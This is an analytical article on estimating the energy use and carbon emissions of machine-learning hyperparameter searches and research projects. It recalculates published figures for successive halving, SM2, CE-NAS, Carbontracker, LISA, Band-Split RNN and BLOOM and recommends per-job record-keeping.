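Someone estimating the energy use of a past search often knows how many trials it had, and sometimes their total running time. Several research groups have recorded the energy used by each trial, which makes it possible to check how well either number predicts a search's energy use. Total running time predicts it fairly well if every trial ran alone on the same hardware. The number of trials predicts it poorly, because trials differ enormously in size and many searches stop most of them early.

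The smallest trials use almost no electricity. *ExaTune* (2026), a paper about testing every combination in a hyperparameter grid, also ran four ordinary search methods for 100 trials each. Each search used less than 3 Wh, or under 0.03 Wh per trial. Testing every combination on four datasets took 3.75 kWh, over 300 times as much per dataset. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) tried 200 designs for an image classifier in 61 minutes, on hardware with a combined rated power of 874 watts. This gives a static estimate of 0.89 kWh, or 4.4 Wh per trial. Even if the hardware drew only a third of its rated power, each trial used about 50 times as much energy as a trial in *ExaTune*'s four ordinary searches.

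### Trials of equal length can use different amounts of energy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, trained five small vision models on a server with one RTX 3080 GPU. Three worked with handwritten digits (MNIST), one classified photographs (CIFAR-10) and one identified pedestrians (Market-1501). For each model, the group varied three hyperparameters one at a time, testing five random values of each and running each value five times, for 375 runs in all. They measured processor and memory energy with RAPL and read the GPU's power from nvidia-smi once a second.

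The table shows how many models had a significant correlation between each hyperparameter and GPU energy or running time. Any rank correlation of at least 0.2 in either direction counted, which is a low threshold.

| Hyperparameter | Range, relative to the default | GPU energy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0.75 to 1.25 times | Rose in 4 of 5 models | Rose in 5 of 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 to 10 times | Fell in 3 of 5 | Fell in 1 of 5 |
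| Gamma (how fast the learning rate shrinks) | 0.2 to 3 times | Fell in 1 of 2 | No correlation |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | 0.2 to 3 times | No correlation in 2 | No correlation |
| Threshold (used in one model's training rule) | 0 to 5 times | Rose in 1 of 1 | No correlation |

The number of epochs had the clearest effect, and changing it was the easiest way to save energy. Of the 25 altered epoch settings, 11 reduced the processor's energy use, and nine of those did so without a loss of accuracy.

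In two models, a higher learning rate went with lower GPU energy but no change in running time, so the GPU must have drawn less power on average. The reason is unclear, since an epoch involves the same arithmetic at any learning rate. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. One of the two models is a Siamese network that compares pairs of digits, and in the paper's opening example, lowering its learning rate reduced GPU energy by about 1.6 kilojoules, which contradicts the paper's correlation table. That difference is less than half a watt-hour, and the paper otherwise reports mostly counts of correlations, so its results can't be used to derive a correction factor for other searches.

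Running time was still a good guide to energy use overall. Across 15 combinations of model and hyperparameter, longer runs used more GPU energy in 14 and more memory energy in all 15. The link was weaker when a second model was training on the same machine: GPU energy rose with running time in only 8 of 12 cases. The sensors cover the whole processor and GPU, so the energy recorded for one model included some of the other's.

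Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues quantified the relationship for running trained models rather than training them. Their software, ECOpt, looks for hyperparameters that combine high accuracy with low energy use. In the 200-trial search, it spread the first 40 trials evenly over 7,680 possible designs and chose the other 160 by Bayesian search. It trained each design on CIFAR-10 with early stopping, then used CodeCarbon to measure the energy needed to classify test images on an A100 GPU.

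Energy had a correlation of 0.79 with running time, 0.26 with the number of arithmetic operations and −0.12 with the number of parameters. Running time therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation in energy, the number of operations for about 7% and the number of parameters for about 1% (the squares of the correlations). The 0.79 may be slightly too high because CodeCarbon's old rule assigned memory a constant 94 watts, which makes the estimated memory energy proportional to running time. The parameter count correlated so weakly with energy partly because some designs included pooling layers, which shrink the data passing through the network and so reduce the computation without changing the number of parameters.

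Batch size had a much larger effect. In a separate test, ECOpt tried ten batch sizes for generating text with Google's Gemma 3 model. The best, 831, produced 38 times as many tokens per joule as a batch size of one. The search used 18.61 Wh, which the larger batch size would save within 4,802 tokens. The effect can be far smaller in training, where GPUs usually process many examples at once. In the denoiser test described earlier, the worst of three batch sizes used 40% more energy than the best.

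Running time is a useful guide to energy use only within one type of machine. The ECOpt experiments, including failed ones, ran for a total of 39.8 hours and used 10.61 kWh, an average of 267 watts. But the machines' rated power ranged from 20 watts for a virtual machine to 874 watts for the A100 system, so multiplying either one's hours by the average would give a badly wrong estimate of its energy use.

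### Successive halving

Many searches save energy by giving every trial a short run and continuing only the best. Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar popularized in 2016, does this in rounds and can keep any fixed fraction of the trials each time, such as a half or a third. For a search that keeps one trial in η each round, *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gives the number of rounds for K trials as the base-η logarithm of K, rounded up. With 27 trials and η = 3, three eliminations leave one trial.

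In the invented example below, each surviving trial's total step count triples from one round to the next. Survivors continue from saved copies of their models, so they run only the additional steps.

| Stage | Trials | Total steps reached by each | New steps for each | Steps run in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
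| 4 | 1 | 27,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | | | | 81,000 |

Multiplying 27 trials by the full length of 27,000 steps gives 729,000 steps, nine times as many as the search actually runs. With the hardware and overheads from the earlier 100-trial example, the search uses 6.1 kWh, but the inflated step count gives an estimate of 54.7 kWh.

Some programs restart the survivors from the beginning in each round. The total is then 108,000 steps, or 8.1 kWh, and the multiplication gives 6.75 times the actual energy. A scheduler's log might list 40 jobs for the 27 trials, one for each trial in each round. An estimator needs to know whether training resumed or restarted, and whether "trials" means settings or jobs.

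*EvE* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, describes a real search of this kind. It began with 48 settings and used successive budgets of 100, 300, 900, 2,700 and 3,000 units per trial. After each round, the best third advanced and continued from where they had stopped. The search used between 13,100 and 15,500 units in total, depending on how the software rounds a third of the 16 settings left after the first round. This is 9% to 11% of the 144,000 units that 48 full trials would have needed.

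Hyperband, a later method from Li and colleagues, runs several of these searches with different balances between the number of trials and the budget for each. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains that this is because nobody knows in advance how early a bad setting will become apparent. Someone estimating energy use can't work out the total from the starting number of trials in just one of these searches.

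### SM2: choosing settings partly by their energy use

Ordinary successive halving ranks trials by performance alone. Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Spend More to Save More (SM2)*, added energy to the ranking. Their search begins with eight batch sizes. Each one trains for one epoch on a quarter of the data while the software tests 20 learning rates, and then receives a score:

score = 0.75 × performance + 0.125 × energy + 0.125 × learning rate

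The software rescales each item from 0 to 1 across the settings and gives lower energy per epoch a higher score. A higher learning rate also scores higher if it is stable, since it may shorten the training. The software then drops the worse half of the settings, trains the rest for five epochs on all the data, and repeats the cycle until one setting is left.

Geißler and colleagues recorded the GPU's energy with a modified version of Carbontracker, running the settings one after another to keep their readings separate. The first three columns of figures are their measurements, and the last is the figure for one ordinary run multiplied by eight.

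| Model | One ordinary run | Search ranked by performance only | SM2 | Eight ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 26.0 Wh | 49.7 Wh | 45.8 Wh | 208 Wh |
| LSTM, household electricity data | 16.4 Wh | 28.0 Wh | 14.8 Wh | 131 Wh |
| Transformer, text | 69.4 Wh | 48.5 Wh | 40.7 Wh | 555 Wh |

Estimating SM2's energy by multiplying by eight, the number of settings in the search, would overstate it by factors of 4.5, 8.9 and 13.6 for the three models. These factors vary so much that no single discount for early stopping would have fitted all three.

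Including energy in the score reduced energy use by 8%, 47% and 16% compared with ranking by performance alone. The large saving for the LSTM came from dropping small batch sizes that used far more energy per epoch. The Transformer chosen this way used less energy but predicted text less well than the one chosen by performance alone.

Geißler and colleagues conclude that SM2 saves energy once it replaces at least two manual training runs. Their figures support this only for ResNet-18, where SM2 used 1.76 times the energy of one ordinary run. For the other two models, SM2 used less energy than one ordinary run, and the published ratios of 1.11 and 1.70 are the ordinary run's energy divided by SM2's. A search over eight settings can use less energy than a single run only if that run used an inefficient setting or lasted longer, so these two results depend heavily on the baseline. The paper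 has no measured comparison with random search or eight complete runs.

### CE-NAS: choosing when to train

Two searches with the same energy use can have different emissions, because the carbon intensity of electricity changes during the day. *CE-NAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of these changes in neural architecture search, a kind of hyperparameter search that looks for good network designs. It has two ways to judge a candidate. Training the candidate is accurate but uses a lot of energy. A supernet, one large network that contains all the candidates, gives a quick but less reliable estimate of each one's accuracy. Every hour, the software forecasts the carbon intensity and divides the GPUs between the two methods, with more training when the electricity is cleaner.

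Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in simulations using carbon-intensity data for California from July 2021. On one benchmark, a search that trained every candidate emitted 3.24 to 7.22 times as much as the other methods, including CE-NAS. The designs it found scored 4,117 on a combined measure of accuracy and energy efficiency, 0.4% more than CE-NAS's 4,100 (the paper gives the difference as 0.034%). Because the simulations assume constant GPU power, they test the choice of method and hour but not differences in power between trials.

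In a real search on CIFAR-10, CE-NAS took 228.6 GPU-hours and emitted 38.53 pounds (17.5 kg) of CO2, according to the paper. Several supernet-only methods took 33.6 GPU-hours and emitted 10.5 kg. That is about 76 grams per GPU-hour for CE-NAS and 313 for the others. Running when electricity was cleaner could explain some of this fourfold gap. The accounting may also explain some of it, because the GPU-hours include training the final models, while the 38.53 pounds cover only the search, according to the text.

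### Predicting a run from its first epoch

If energy use early in a trial were representative of the rest, a researcher could measure a few minutes of each trial and estimate the total. Carbontracker makes this kind of estimate. It measures one epoch by default, or more if the user chooses, and multiplies the average energy and time per epoch by the planned number of epochs. It then uses a forecast of carbon intensity to estimate emissions.

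Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, tested the method on networks that outline organs and blood vessels in medical images, using one Titan RTX GPU. Predictions from a single epoch were off by 0.8–4.6% for time, 4.9–19.1% for energy and 7.3–19.9% for emissions. The paper prints the log of one run of 100 epochs:

| | Predicted after one epoch | Recorded at the end | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
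| Time | 1 h 54 min 54 s | 1 h 55 min 55 s | −0.9% |
| Energy | 1.16 kWh | 1.33 kWh | −13% |
| Carbon intensity | 54.1 g/kWh | 58.3 g/kWh | −7% |
| Emissions | 62.7 g | 77.7 g | −19% |

The predicted time was almost exactly right, so nearly all of the energy error came from the power estimate. Including the software's default PUE of 1.58, the prediction implies an average of 606 watts, compared with 691 watts over the whole run. Anthony and colleagues found that the first epoch often used less energy than later ones, so leaving it out of the calculation would probably improve the prediction.

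These errors are relative to Carbontracker's own readings, which are too low. In the denoiser test, it recorded 64% of the wall meter's total, so a prediction 13% below its reading would have been 56% of that total.

Extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the run resembles the start and that the run reaches its planned end. One of the medical models had a maximum of 200 epochs, but early stopping ended its two runs after 90 and 97. A prediction for all 200 would have been more than twice the actual energy use, even with a perfect measurement of the first epoch. A researcher also can't reuse the energy per epoch for a trial with a different batch size, because it differed by up to 40% between batch sizes in the denoiser test. On a shared machine, another user's job that starts or ends after the first epoch changes both the speed of the trial and the power the sensors record.

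### Predicting energy from a model's design

A formula based on the model's design could avoid measuring each trial at all. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, fitted one to 410 configurations of BERT, a language model, on a machine with eight RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. The configurations varied in depth, width, batch size and the way they divided work between GPUs, and each trained for five epochs. The result was:

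energy ≈ e^(−10.52) × C^0.20 × M^0.10 × η^(−1.06) × Ψ

C is the amount of computation. M is a proxy for memory traffic, the data moving between the GPU's processor and its memory, and equals batch size × text length × model width × number of layers. η is parallel efficiency, the speedup from using several GPUs divided by the number of GPUs. Ψ is a constant that depends on how the GPUs share the work.

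According to the formula, doubling the computation adds about 15% to the energy and doubling the memory traffic adds 7%, while halving the parallel efficiency roughly doubles the energy. Using more GPUs shortened the training but raised its total energy use, so the fastest configurations often did not use the least energy. Wall-clock time is therefore a poor guide to energy use here. GPU-hours would capture at least part of the increase, because they rise whenever doubling the GPUs does not halve the time.

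The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of energy, compared with 78% without parallel efficiency. Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes a test on held-out configurations, but the 85% matches the fit to all 410 configurations, so errors on new ones may be larger. The paper gives the typical error as 0.385 kWh, which can't be right because the runs used only roughly 0.001 to 0.1 kWh. If the figure is in the logarithm of energy, as the method suggests, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5.

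That might be good enough to rank designs before a search, but the individual terms don't have a reliable physical meaning. Relative to a single GPU, Ψ is about 217 for one way of sharing the work and 2,100 for the other, although the largest measured energy was only about 100 times the smallest. The small exponent on computation also can't apply to the length of a run, because training the same model for twice as many steps uses about twice the energy, rather than the 15% more that the exponent implies.

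The formula is much less accurate outside the range of the experiments. For GPT-3, it gives 17 MWh with one way of sharing the work and 696 MWh with the other, while the reported figure is 1,287 MWh. Across five large models, the higher estimates were within a factor of three of the reported figures, and the lower ones were 14 to 74 times too small. Without the reported figures, an estimator would have had no good way to choose between the higher and lower estimates. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents these comparisons as rough consistency checks.

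### Searches on thousands of GPUs

The measured trials above ran on single machines, mostly with one GPU, and often lasted minutes. They leave out the network between machines, the work lost when a machine fails, and the time GPUs spend waiting for the slowest one in their group. A larger search can also leave GPUs idle in ways that a one-GPU experiment never does.

Suppose the search with 27 trials reserves 27 GPUs, one for each trial, until it ends. After the first 1,000 steps, 18 of them are idle, and for the last 18,000 steps only one is working. The reservation lasts as long as 27,000 steps, so the log shows enough GPU time for 27 × 27,000 = 729,000 steps, although the search trained for only 81,000. This total is the same as the earlier estimate that was nine times too high.

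The true energy lies between the two estimates. The eight-GPU server in the tracker tests drew about 745 watts when idle, or 93 watts per GPU. At that rate, the idle GPUs would add about 10 kWh after PUE, bringing the search to 16 kWh instead of 6.1 kWh. Software that immediately gives freed GPUs new trials avoids most of this waste. Estimating the energy of a search on a large cluster therefore requires the hours reserved, the hours spent training, and the power drawn when idle and when training.

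## Two research projects counted from their job logs

The searches in the previous section lasted hours or days, but a research project can run thousands of jobs over several months, including crashes, repeats and abandoned ideas. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) added up every job behind one language-processing model. They had an exact count of the hours but little information about power. In *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research*, Magron, Serizel and Douwes (2026) tracked energy while their models trained and estimated a total for the whole project, but they published no count of jobs or hours.

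### LISA: 4,789 jobs in 172 days

Strubell, Verga and colleagues introduced LISA in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018). The model analyzes the grammar of a sentence and works out who did what to whom. They wrote that they chose the hyperparameters with "a small grid search" and trained each model for at most four days on one Titan X GPU. From the paper alone, a reader could calculate a maximum of 96 GPU-hours for one model but would have to guess the total for the project.

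The log contained 2,500 times as many GPU-hours. Over 172 days, the project ran 123 small grid searches, which produced 4,789 jobs and used 239,942 GPU-hours. That equals 58 GPUs running continuously for the whole period. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which Strubell and colleagues took as a sign of a crash, and the longest lasted nine days.

The paper gives the average job length as 52 hours, but dividing the total hours by the number of jobs gives 50. At 52 hours per job, the total would be about 249,000 hours, 4% more than reported. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The average may exclude some of the crashed jobs, since leaving out about 175 that ended almost immediately would raise it from 50 to 52 hours.

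The number of jobs alone would have given a poor estimate of the total GPU-hours. Strubell and colleagues give the length of one complete training run as 120 hours, a day more than the maximum in the LISA paper. Multiplying 4,789 jobs by 120 hours gives about 575,000 GPU-hours, 2.4 times the real figure. Crashed jobs raise the job count but add few hours. If 1,000 of the jobs had failed after three minutes, they would have used 50 GPU-hours, or 0.02% of the actual total.

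### Rebuilding the 36-ton estimate

Strubell and colleagues published the project's emissions as 78,468 pounds of CO2e, or 35.6 metric tons. They didn't publish its energy use in kilowatt-hours, but they did give an electricity cost of $9,870 at $0.12 per kWh, from which the rest of the calculation follows:

- $9,870 ÷ $0.12 per kWh = 82,250 kWh
- 82,250 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh = 78,467 lb, which matches the published figure apart from rounding
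- 82,250 kWh ÷ 239,942 GPU-hours = 343 watts per GPU, including the data center's overhead
- 343 watts ÷ a PUE of 1.58 = 217 watts per GPU, including the processors and memory of the host machine

The same rates reproduce the published figures for a single training run and can be used to calculate the missing figures for a round of tuning. Strubell and colleagues assumed that adapting LISA to a new dataset would take 24 full-length jobs.

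| | GPU-hours | Electricity cost | Energy, with PUE | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 120 | $5 | 41 kWh | 39 lb (18 kg) |
| One tuning round, 24 jobs | 2,880 | $118 | About 985 kWh | About 940 lb (430 kg) |
| Whole project | 239,942 | $9,870 | 82,250 kWh | 78,468 lb (35.6 t) |

The project therefore used about 2,000 times as much energy as one training run. This ratio overstates the size of development relative to the published results, because the LISA paper reports results for about ten separately trained models. They cover two datasets, two kinds of word representation, and versions with and without the grammatical component. Ten runs of 120 hours would take 1,200 GPU-hours, about 0.5% of the hours in the log.

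The tuning round of 24 jobs also used more GPU time than the average search in the log, at 2,880 GPU-hours compared with about 1,950. The 123 searches averaged 39 jobs each, but many of those jobs were short.

### Power readings from other training runs

The log had no power data. Strubell and colleagues trained several well-known language models for up to a day each, sampling the GPU's power with nvidia-smi and the processor's with RAPL. They then multiplied the average power by the full training time. The paper doesn't give a power reading for LISA itself, so the figure of 217 watts is inferred from its other figures.

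The value is plausible. Nvidia rates both GPU types in the log, the Titan X and the M40, at 250 watts. A static estimate using that rating and the same PUE, excluding the host machine, would be 94,800 kWh, 15% higher. But the test runs used Titan X and GTX 1080 Ti cards, so the paper has no measurements for the M40s, which made up 28% of the GPUs.

The method could also have counted some power more than once. For each job, it adds the power of all the processors and memory in the machine to the power of the GPUs that the job uses. If four one-GPU jobs shared a machine, the project's total would include the host's power four times. The method also leaves out fans and power-supply losses, which makes the estimate too low. The published figures don't show which error was larger.

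### The halved carbon factor

The location of the machines had a larger effect on the emissions estimate. Strubell and colleagues used a US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, arguing that Amazon's cloud service, the largest, had a mix of energy sources similar to the country's. A year later, a short version of the paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2020), cut the factor to 0.477 because newer reports indicated that Amazon got 50% of its energy from renewable sources. It repeated the hours and electricity cost for LISA but gave no new emissions figure. The new factor would reduce LISA's total to 17.8 metric tons.

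Halving the factor probably overcorrected, because the 0.954 average already reflects a US electricity supply that was 17% renewable by their own figures. If the other 83% produced all the emissions, each non-renewable kilowatt-hour emitted 0.954 ÷ 0.83 = 1.15 pounds. A half-renewable supply would then emit about 0.575 pounds per kWh, and LISA's total would be 21.4 metric tons.

It's also unclear whether a cloud company's energy mix is relevant to LISA. Strubell and colleagues worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which has its own cluster of 400 GPUs, called Gypsum. According to UMass Amherst (2021), the cluster is in a data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Unity's *Gypsum partitions*, a help page for the cluster's users, lists groups of M40 and Titan X cards, the same two types as in the LISA log. This evidence is circumstantial, and neither paper names the site. If the jobs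 did run there, a regional carbon factor would fit better. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary Data* (2025) lists New England's 2023 emission rate as 0.543 pounds per kWh, 30% below the national average of 0.771. The LISA jobs ran at least five years earlier, so these rates give only a rough idea of the difference.

The PUE of 1.58 was a global average for data centers. In 2020, Strubell and colleagues acknowledged that many cloud providers reported values below 1.2, but they kept 1.58 because GPUs and similar hardware can produce up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers. But more heat doesn't necessarily raise PUE, because a machine that gives off 66% more heat also draws 66% more electricity. The cooling load and the equipment's own consumption both increase, and PUE depends on the ratio between them.

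| Assumption | LISA project total |
|---|---|
| As published in 2019 (PUE 1.58, 0.954 lb/kWh) | 35.6 t |
| PUE of 1.2 | 27.0 t |
| Half-renewable supply, 0.575 lb/kWh | 21.4 t |
| New England in 2023, 0.543 lb/kWh | 20.3 t |
| Factor from the 2020 version, 0.477 lb/kWh | 17.8 t |

Every row uses the same 239,942 GPU-hours and 217 watts. The twofold range comes entirely from facts about the site that the paper could have stated in one sentence. The 2019 paper also contains an estimate for an architecture search. Strubell and colleagues had no job log for that search, and Patterson and colleagues later found the estimate to be 88 times too high.

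### Band-Split RNN: 21 configurations and a 23 MWh project

Band-Split RNN is a neural network that separates a song into vocals, bass, drums and everything else. Its creators released only part of their code, so Magron and colleagues rebuilt the training procedure from the paper and tested many details that the paper did not specify. They first fell short of the original results and then exceeded them with a modified version.

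Their results table lists 21 configurations. Each needs four separately trained networks, one for each part of the song, and the energy figures cover all four. The group trained the small configurations mostly on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and the large ones on two L40S GPUs, using Grid'5000, the French computing network that also hosted several of the tracker tests. They ran CodeCarbon during training and, because it tends to underestimate, also applied the static formula from Green Algorithms. They used a PUE of 1.5, as the computing platform recommended.

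| Configuration | CodeCarbon | Green Algorithms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 127 kWh | 168 kWh | +32% |
| Small model with a longer time window | 58 kWh | 92 kWh | +59% |
| Original size | 230 kWh | 321 kWh | +40% |
| Original size, trained for longer | 354 kWh | 495 kWh | +40% |
| Best model | 508 kWh | 711 kWh | +40% |
| All 21 configurations | 3,476 kWh | 4,808 kWh | +38% |

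The difference between the methods ranged from 30% to 61%, so a researcher couldn't convert one column into the other with a fixed factor. It was largest for the model with a longer time window and for two models that process both stereo channels together. These models process fewer pieces of data per song, so they may have kept the GPUs less busy, which would lower the measured power but not the rated power. The method also affects how much energy a design appears to save. Compared with the base model, the longer window saves 54% according to CodeCarbon and 45% according to Green Algorithms.

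An earlier draft by Magron and colleagues makes clear that the CodeCarbon figures already include the PUE of 1.5. These figures are the same in both versions for almost every configuration. Without the PUE, training the best model used 339 kWh according to CodeCarbon and 474 kWh according to the Green Algorithms formula.

The total of 4,808 kWh is slightly off. Magron and colleagues trained the base model three times but entered the average, which leaves out two runs' worth of energy, or 336 kWh. They also listed the original-size model twice, the second time after further training. The second entry appears to include the energy of the first, which would count 321 kWh twice. The two errors nearly cancel, and correcting both gives 4,823 kWh. A reader can find them only by comparing the table with the text.

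Using the Green Algorithms formula, Magron and colleagues estimated that the whole project used 23 MWh, including prototypes, preliminary experiments, unreported variants, and running the trained models. The 21 configurations account for about a fifth of that. Some of the rest was used by interrupted and redundant runs caused by the group's own programming mistakes. They argue that part of the total was avoidable, since having the complete original code would have spared them many trial-and-error experiments.

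In one of their early experiments, training stopped once the model had gone ten epochs without improving. Raising that limit to 30 epochs made the results more consistent between runs but multiplied the energy use by 2.3. Someone estimating the project's energy use from its number of runs would need to know which limit each run used.

For simplicity, Magron and colleagues calculated the project total with the Green Algorithms formula alone. A static estimate like this can be accurate for long training runs that keep the GPUs busy, but it may be much too high for debugging and interrupted runs. Another static calculator's estimate was much too high for the lightly loaded denoiser job. If the 38% difference between the methods held for the whole project, CodeCarbon's total would have been about 17 MWh.

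The paper gives no emissions figure. RTE, France's transmission grid operator, reports that French power generation emitted 19.6 grams of CO2e per kWh in 2025, or 29.0 grams including the life cycle of power stations and fuels. At those rates, generating 23 MWh would emit about 450 kg of CO2e, or 670 kg including the life cycle. Some of the work may have taken place before 2025, when French electricity was more carbon-intensive.

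### Ratios of 2,000, 136 and 32

Magron and colleagues' project used 32 times as much energy as training the best model, or 136 times as much as training the base model. They describe the project's energy use as typical of development work and mention LISA's much higher ratio of about 2,000 for comparison.

The ratios of 2,000 for LISA and 32 for Band-Split RNN differ 62-fold, mostly because of the size of the model used for comparison. Training the best Band-Split RNN model took 711 kWh, 17 times as much as the 41 kWh for one LISA run. The rest of the gap arises because the LISA project used 3.6 times as much energy as the Band-Split RNN project.

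This is a problem for anyone estimating a project's total from its final run. For projects that didn't keep track of their experiments, Dainelli and colleagues list a "Pragmatic Scaling Factor", which they describe as deliberately rough. The developers choose a number to represent all the earlier work and multiply the final run's energy by it. Using LISA's factor for the best Band-Split RNN model would give 1,420 MWh instead of 23, while using a factor of 32 for LISA would give 1.3 MWh instead of 82. For large language models, the factors are smaller still, roughly four to ten at three developers, judging by spending. A developer who knows how many runs took place, and roughly how long they lasted, can make a better estimate from those figures than by borrowing another project's factor.

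### What to record so that others can redo the sum

The two papers make different things countable. Here, the LISA figures are those in the 2019 paper.

| | LISA | Band-Split RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and GPU-hours | 4,789 jobs, 239,942 hours | Not reported |
| Hardware | Share of each GPU type | GPU type for each model size |
| Power | Sampled in separate, shorter runs | Tracked during training, and estimated from specifications |
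| Energy for individual models | One typical run | 21 configurations |
| Energy for the project | 82,250 kWh, derived from the cost | 23,000 kWh |
| PUE | 1.58, a global average | 1.5, recommended by the platform |
| Emissions | 35.6 t, at a US average | Not reported |

Readers can recalculate LISA's total from its hours using a different power, PUE or carbon factor, as in the table of alternatives above. They can adjust the Band-Split RNN total for a different PUE or carbon factor, but can't recalculate it from the hours. The Band-Split RNN paper gives figures for individual configurations, so readers can compare designs, which the LISA paper's totals don't allow. Neither paper divides the project's energy among searches, failures, ablations and final runs.

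Strubell and colleagues recommended that researchers report training time, computing resources and how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters. They also wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations needed to finish training. That would help someone planning to train the model on different machines. To recalculate the energy that a project has already used, a reader needs a more detailed record, with one row for each job:

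- **Start, end and final state.** Each attempt at a restarted job needs its own row, so that the hours before a crash stay in the total.
- **GPU type, number of GPUs and share of the machine.** With these, a reader could apply a separate power figure to LISA's M40s and avoid counting the host's power several times.
- **Purpose.** A label such as "search," "ablation," "debugging" or "final run" is enough to separate development from the published result.
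- **Steps planned and completed, and any earlier job it continued.** This would have shown whether the longer Band-Split RNN run included the energy of the shorter one.
- **Energy before PUE, with the software, version and settings that produced it.** If the job had no tracker, the record should give the assumed power instead.

For the project as a whole, the record should also give the site, the dates, the PUE and the carbon factor, with a source and year for the last two. It should state what the total covers, since the Band-Split RNN figure includes running the models and the LISA figure covers only training jobs. If some runs are missing, researchers can estimate their energy on a separate line to keep it distinct from the recorded energy.

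This record-keeping takes little storage or effort if it starts with the first experiment. LISA's 4,789 jobs would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet, and the cluster's scheduler can already fill in much of each row. Dainelli and colleagues recommend experiment-tracking programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which can link each run to the exact version of the code and help prevent the redundant runs that added to the Band-Split RNN total. They also cite a survey of 12 leading weather and climate models. Three had no published computing figure, and the figures for the other nine covered only the final run.

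## BLOOM: one training run with several published totals

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. Published estimates of emissions from its final training run range from 24.7 to 81 metric tons of CO2e, although all are based on the same number of GPU-hours. They differ mainly in how much of the supercomputer's other electricity use they include and whether they count emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

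More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM in BigScience, a year-long open project that ended in May 2022. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, divided the emissions into three parts: electricity for training, electricity for keeping the cluster on, and hardware manufacturing. Later studies have often used the same division. Short lists of models tend to repeat only the smallest total, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still gives 433 MWh and 24.7 tons.

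### From GPU-hours to 24.7 tons

The final run lasted 118 days and used an average of 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers. The smallest total takes two multiplications:

- 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh
- 433,196 kWh × 0.057 kg of CO2e per kWh = 24,692 kg, or 24.7 tons

This is a static estimate because it uses the A100's rated power, 400 watts. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't track power throughout the run, but they observed that GPU utilization was close to 100%. That supports using a high figure, though a fully utilized GPU can still draw less than its rated power. They left out the host processors, which they expected to use about a fortieth as much energy as the GPUs.

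The 24.7 tons exclude server overhead and PUE. To compare BLOOM with other models, the group applied a PUE of 1.2, which gives 30 tons. The carbon intensity of 57 grams per kWh is for France. *LLaMA* (2023) recalculated BLOOM's emissions for an average US grid, and *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) arrived at 220 tons because of its assumptions about the location and electricity mix.

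### What "idle consumption" measured

PUE doesn't show how much electricity idle servers use, so Luccioni and colleagues measured the power draw of Jean Zay's A100 section in three states.

| State of the cluster | Additional power | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| Servers off; network, storage and cooling on | 27 kW | 27 kW |
| Servers on, but running nothing | 64 kW | 91 kW |
| Servers training BLOOM | 109 kW | 200 kW |

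They called the last 109 kW dynamic consumption and the other 91 kW idle consumption. "Idle" is a confusing name, because the cluster also draws this base load during training. Over the 2,820 hours that 384 GPUs would need to accumulate the run's GPU-hours, the base load comes to 256,646 kWh and 14.6 tons of emissions.

Adding this to the 24.7 tons gives 39.3 tons for electricity, which is probably too high. The two parts together imply an average of 245 kW, but the measured total was 200 kW. A GPU's rated power already includes its idle power, so adding the servers' idle power counts some power twice. The GPUs may also have drawn less than 400 watts each.

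Using the measured 200 kW for the whole run gives 564 MWh and 32 tons. The simple estimate with a PUE of 1.2 was closer to this than the more detailed sum was. Even 32 tons could be slightly high if the measurement included servers that the run did not use.

### Why one paper gives 81 tons and another 50.5

The model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports total emissions of about 81 tons. The table compares the components of that total with those reported by Luccioni and colleagues and with a recalculation from the measured power.

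| | Model paper | Luccioni and colleagues | Recalculated from 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consumption | 25 t | 24.7 t | 17.5 t |
| Idle consumption | 45 t | 14.6 t | 14.6 t |
| Embodied emissions | 11 t | 11.2 t | 11.2 t |
| Total | 81 t | 50.5 t | About 43 t |

The two published totals differ only in idle consumption. Luccioni and colleagues gave the 50.5-ton figure in a preprint in November 2022, the same month the model paper came out, so it isn't a later correction. A version of the model paper revised in 2023 still gives 81 tons and refers readers to the other study for more information.

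Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the power measurements suggest a likely cause. Dynamic consumption was 54.5% of the 200 kW. If 24.7 tons were 54.5% of the emissions from electricity, the total from electricity would be 45.3 tons. The model paper may have listed this total as idle consumption and then added the 25 tons again, which would produce both its 45 tons and its overall total of 81 tons.

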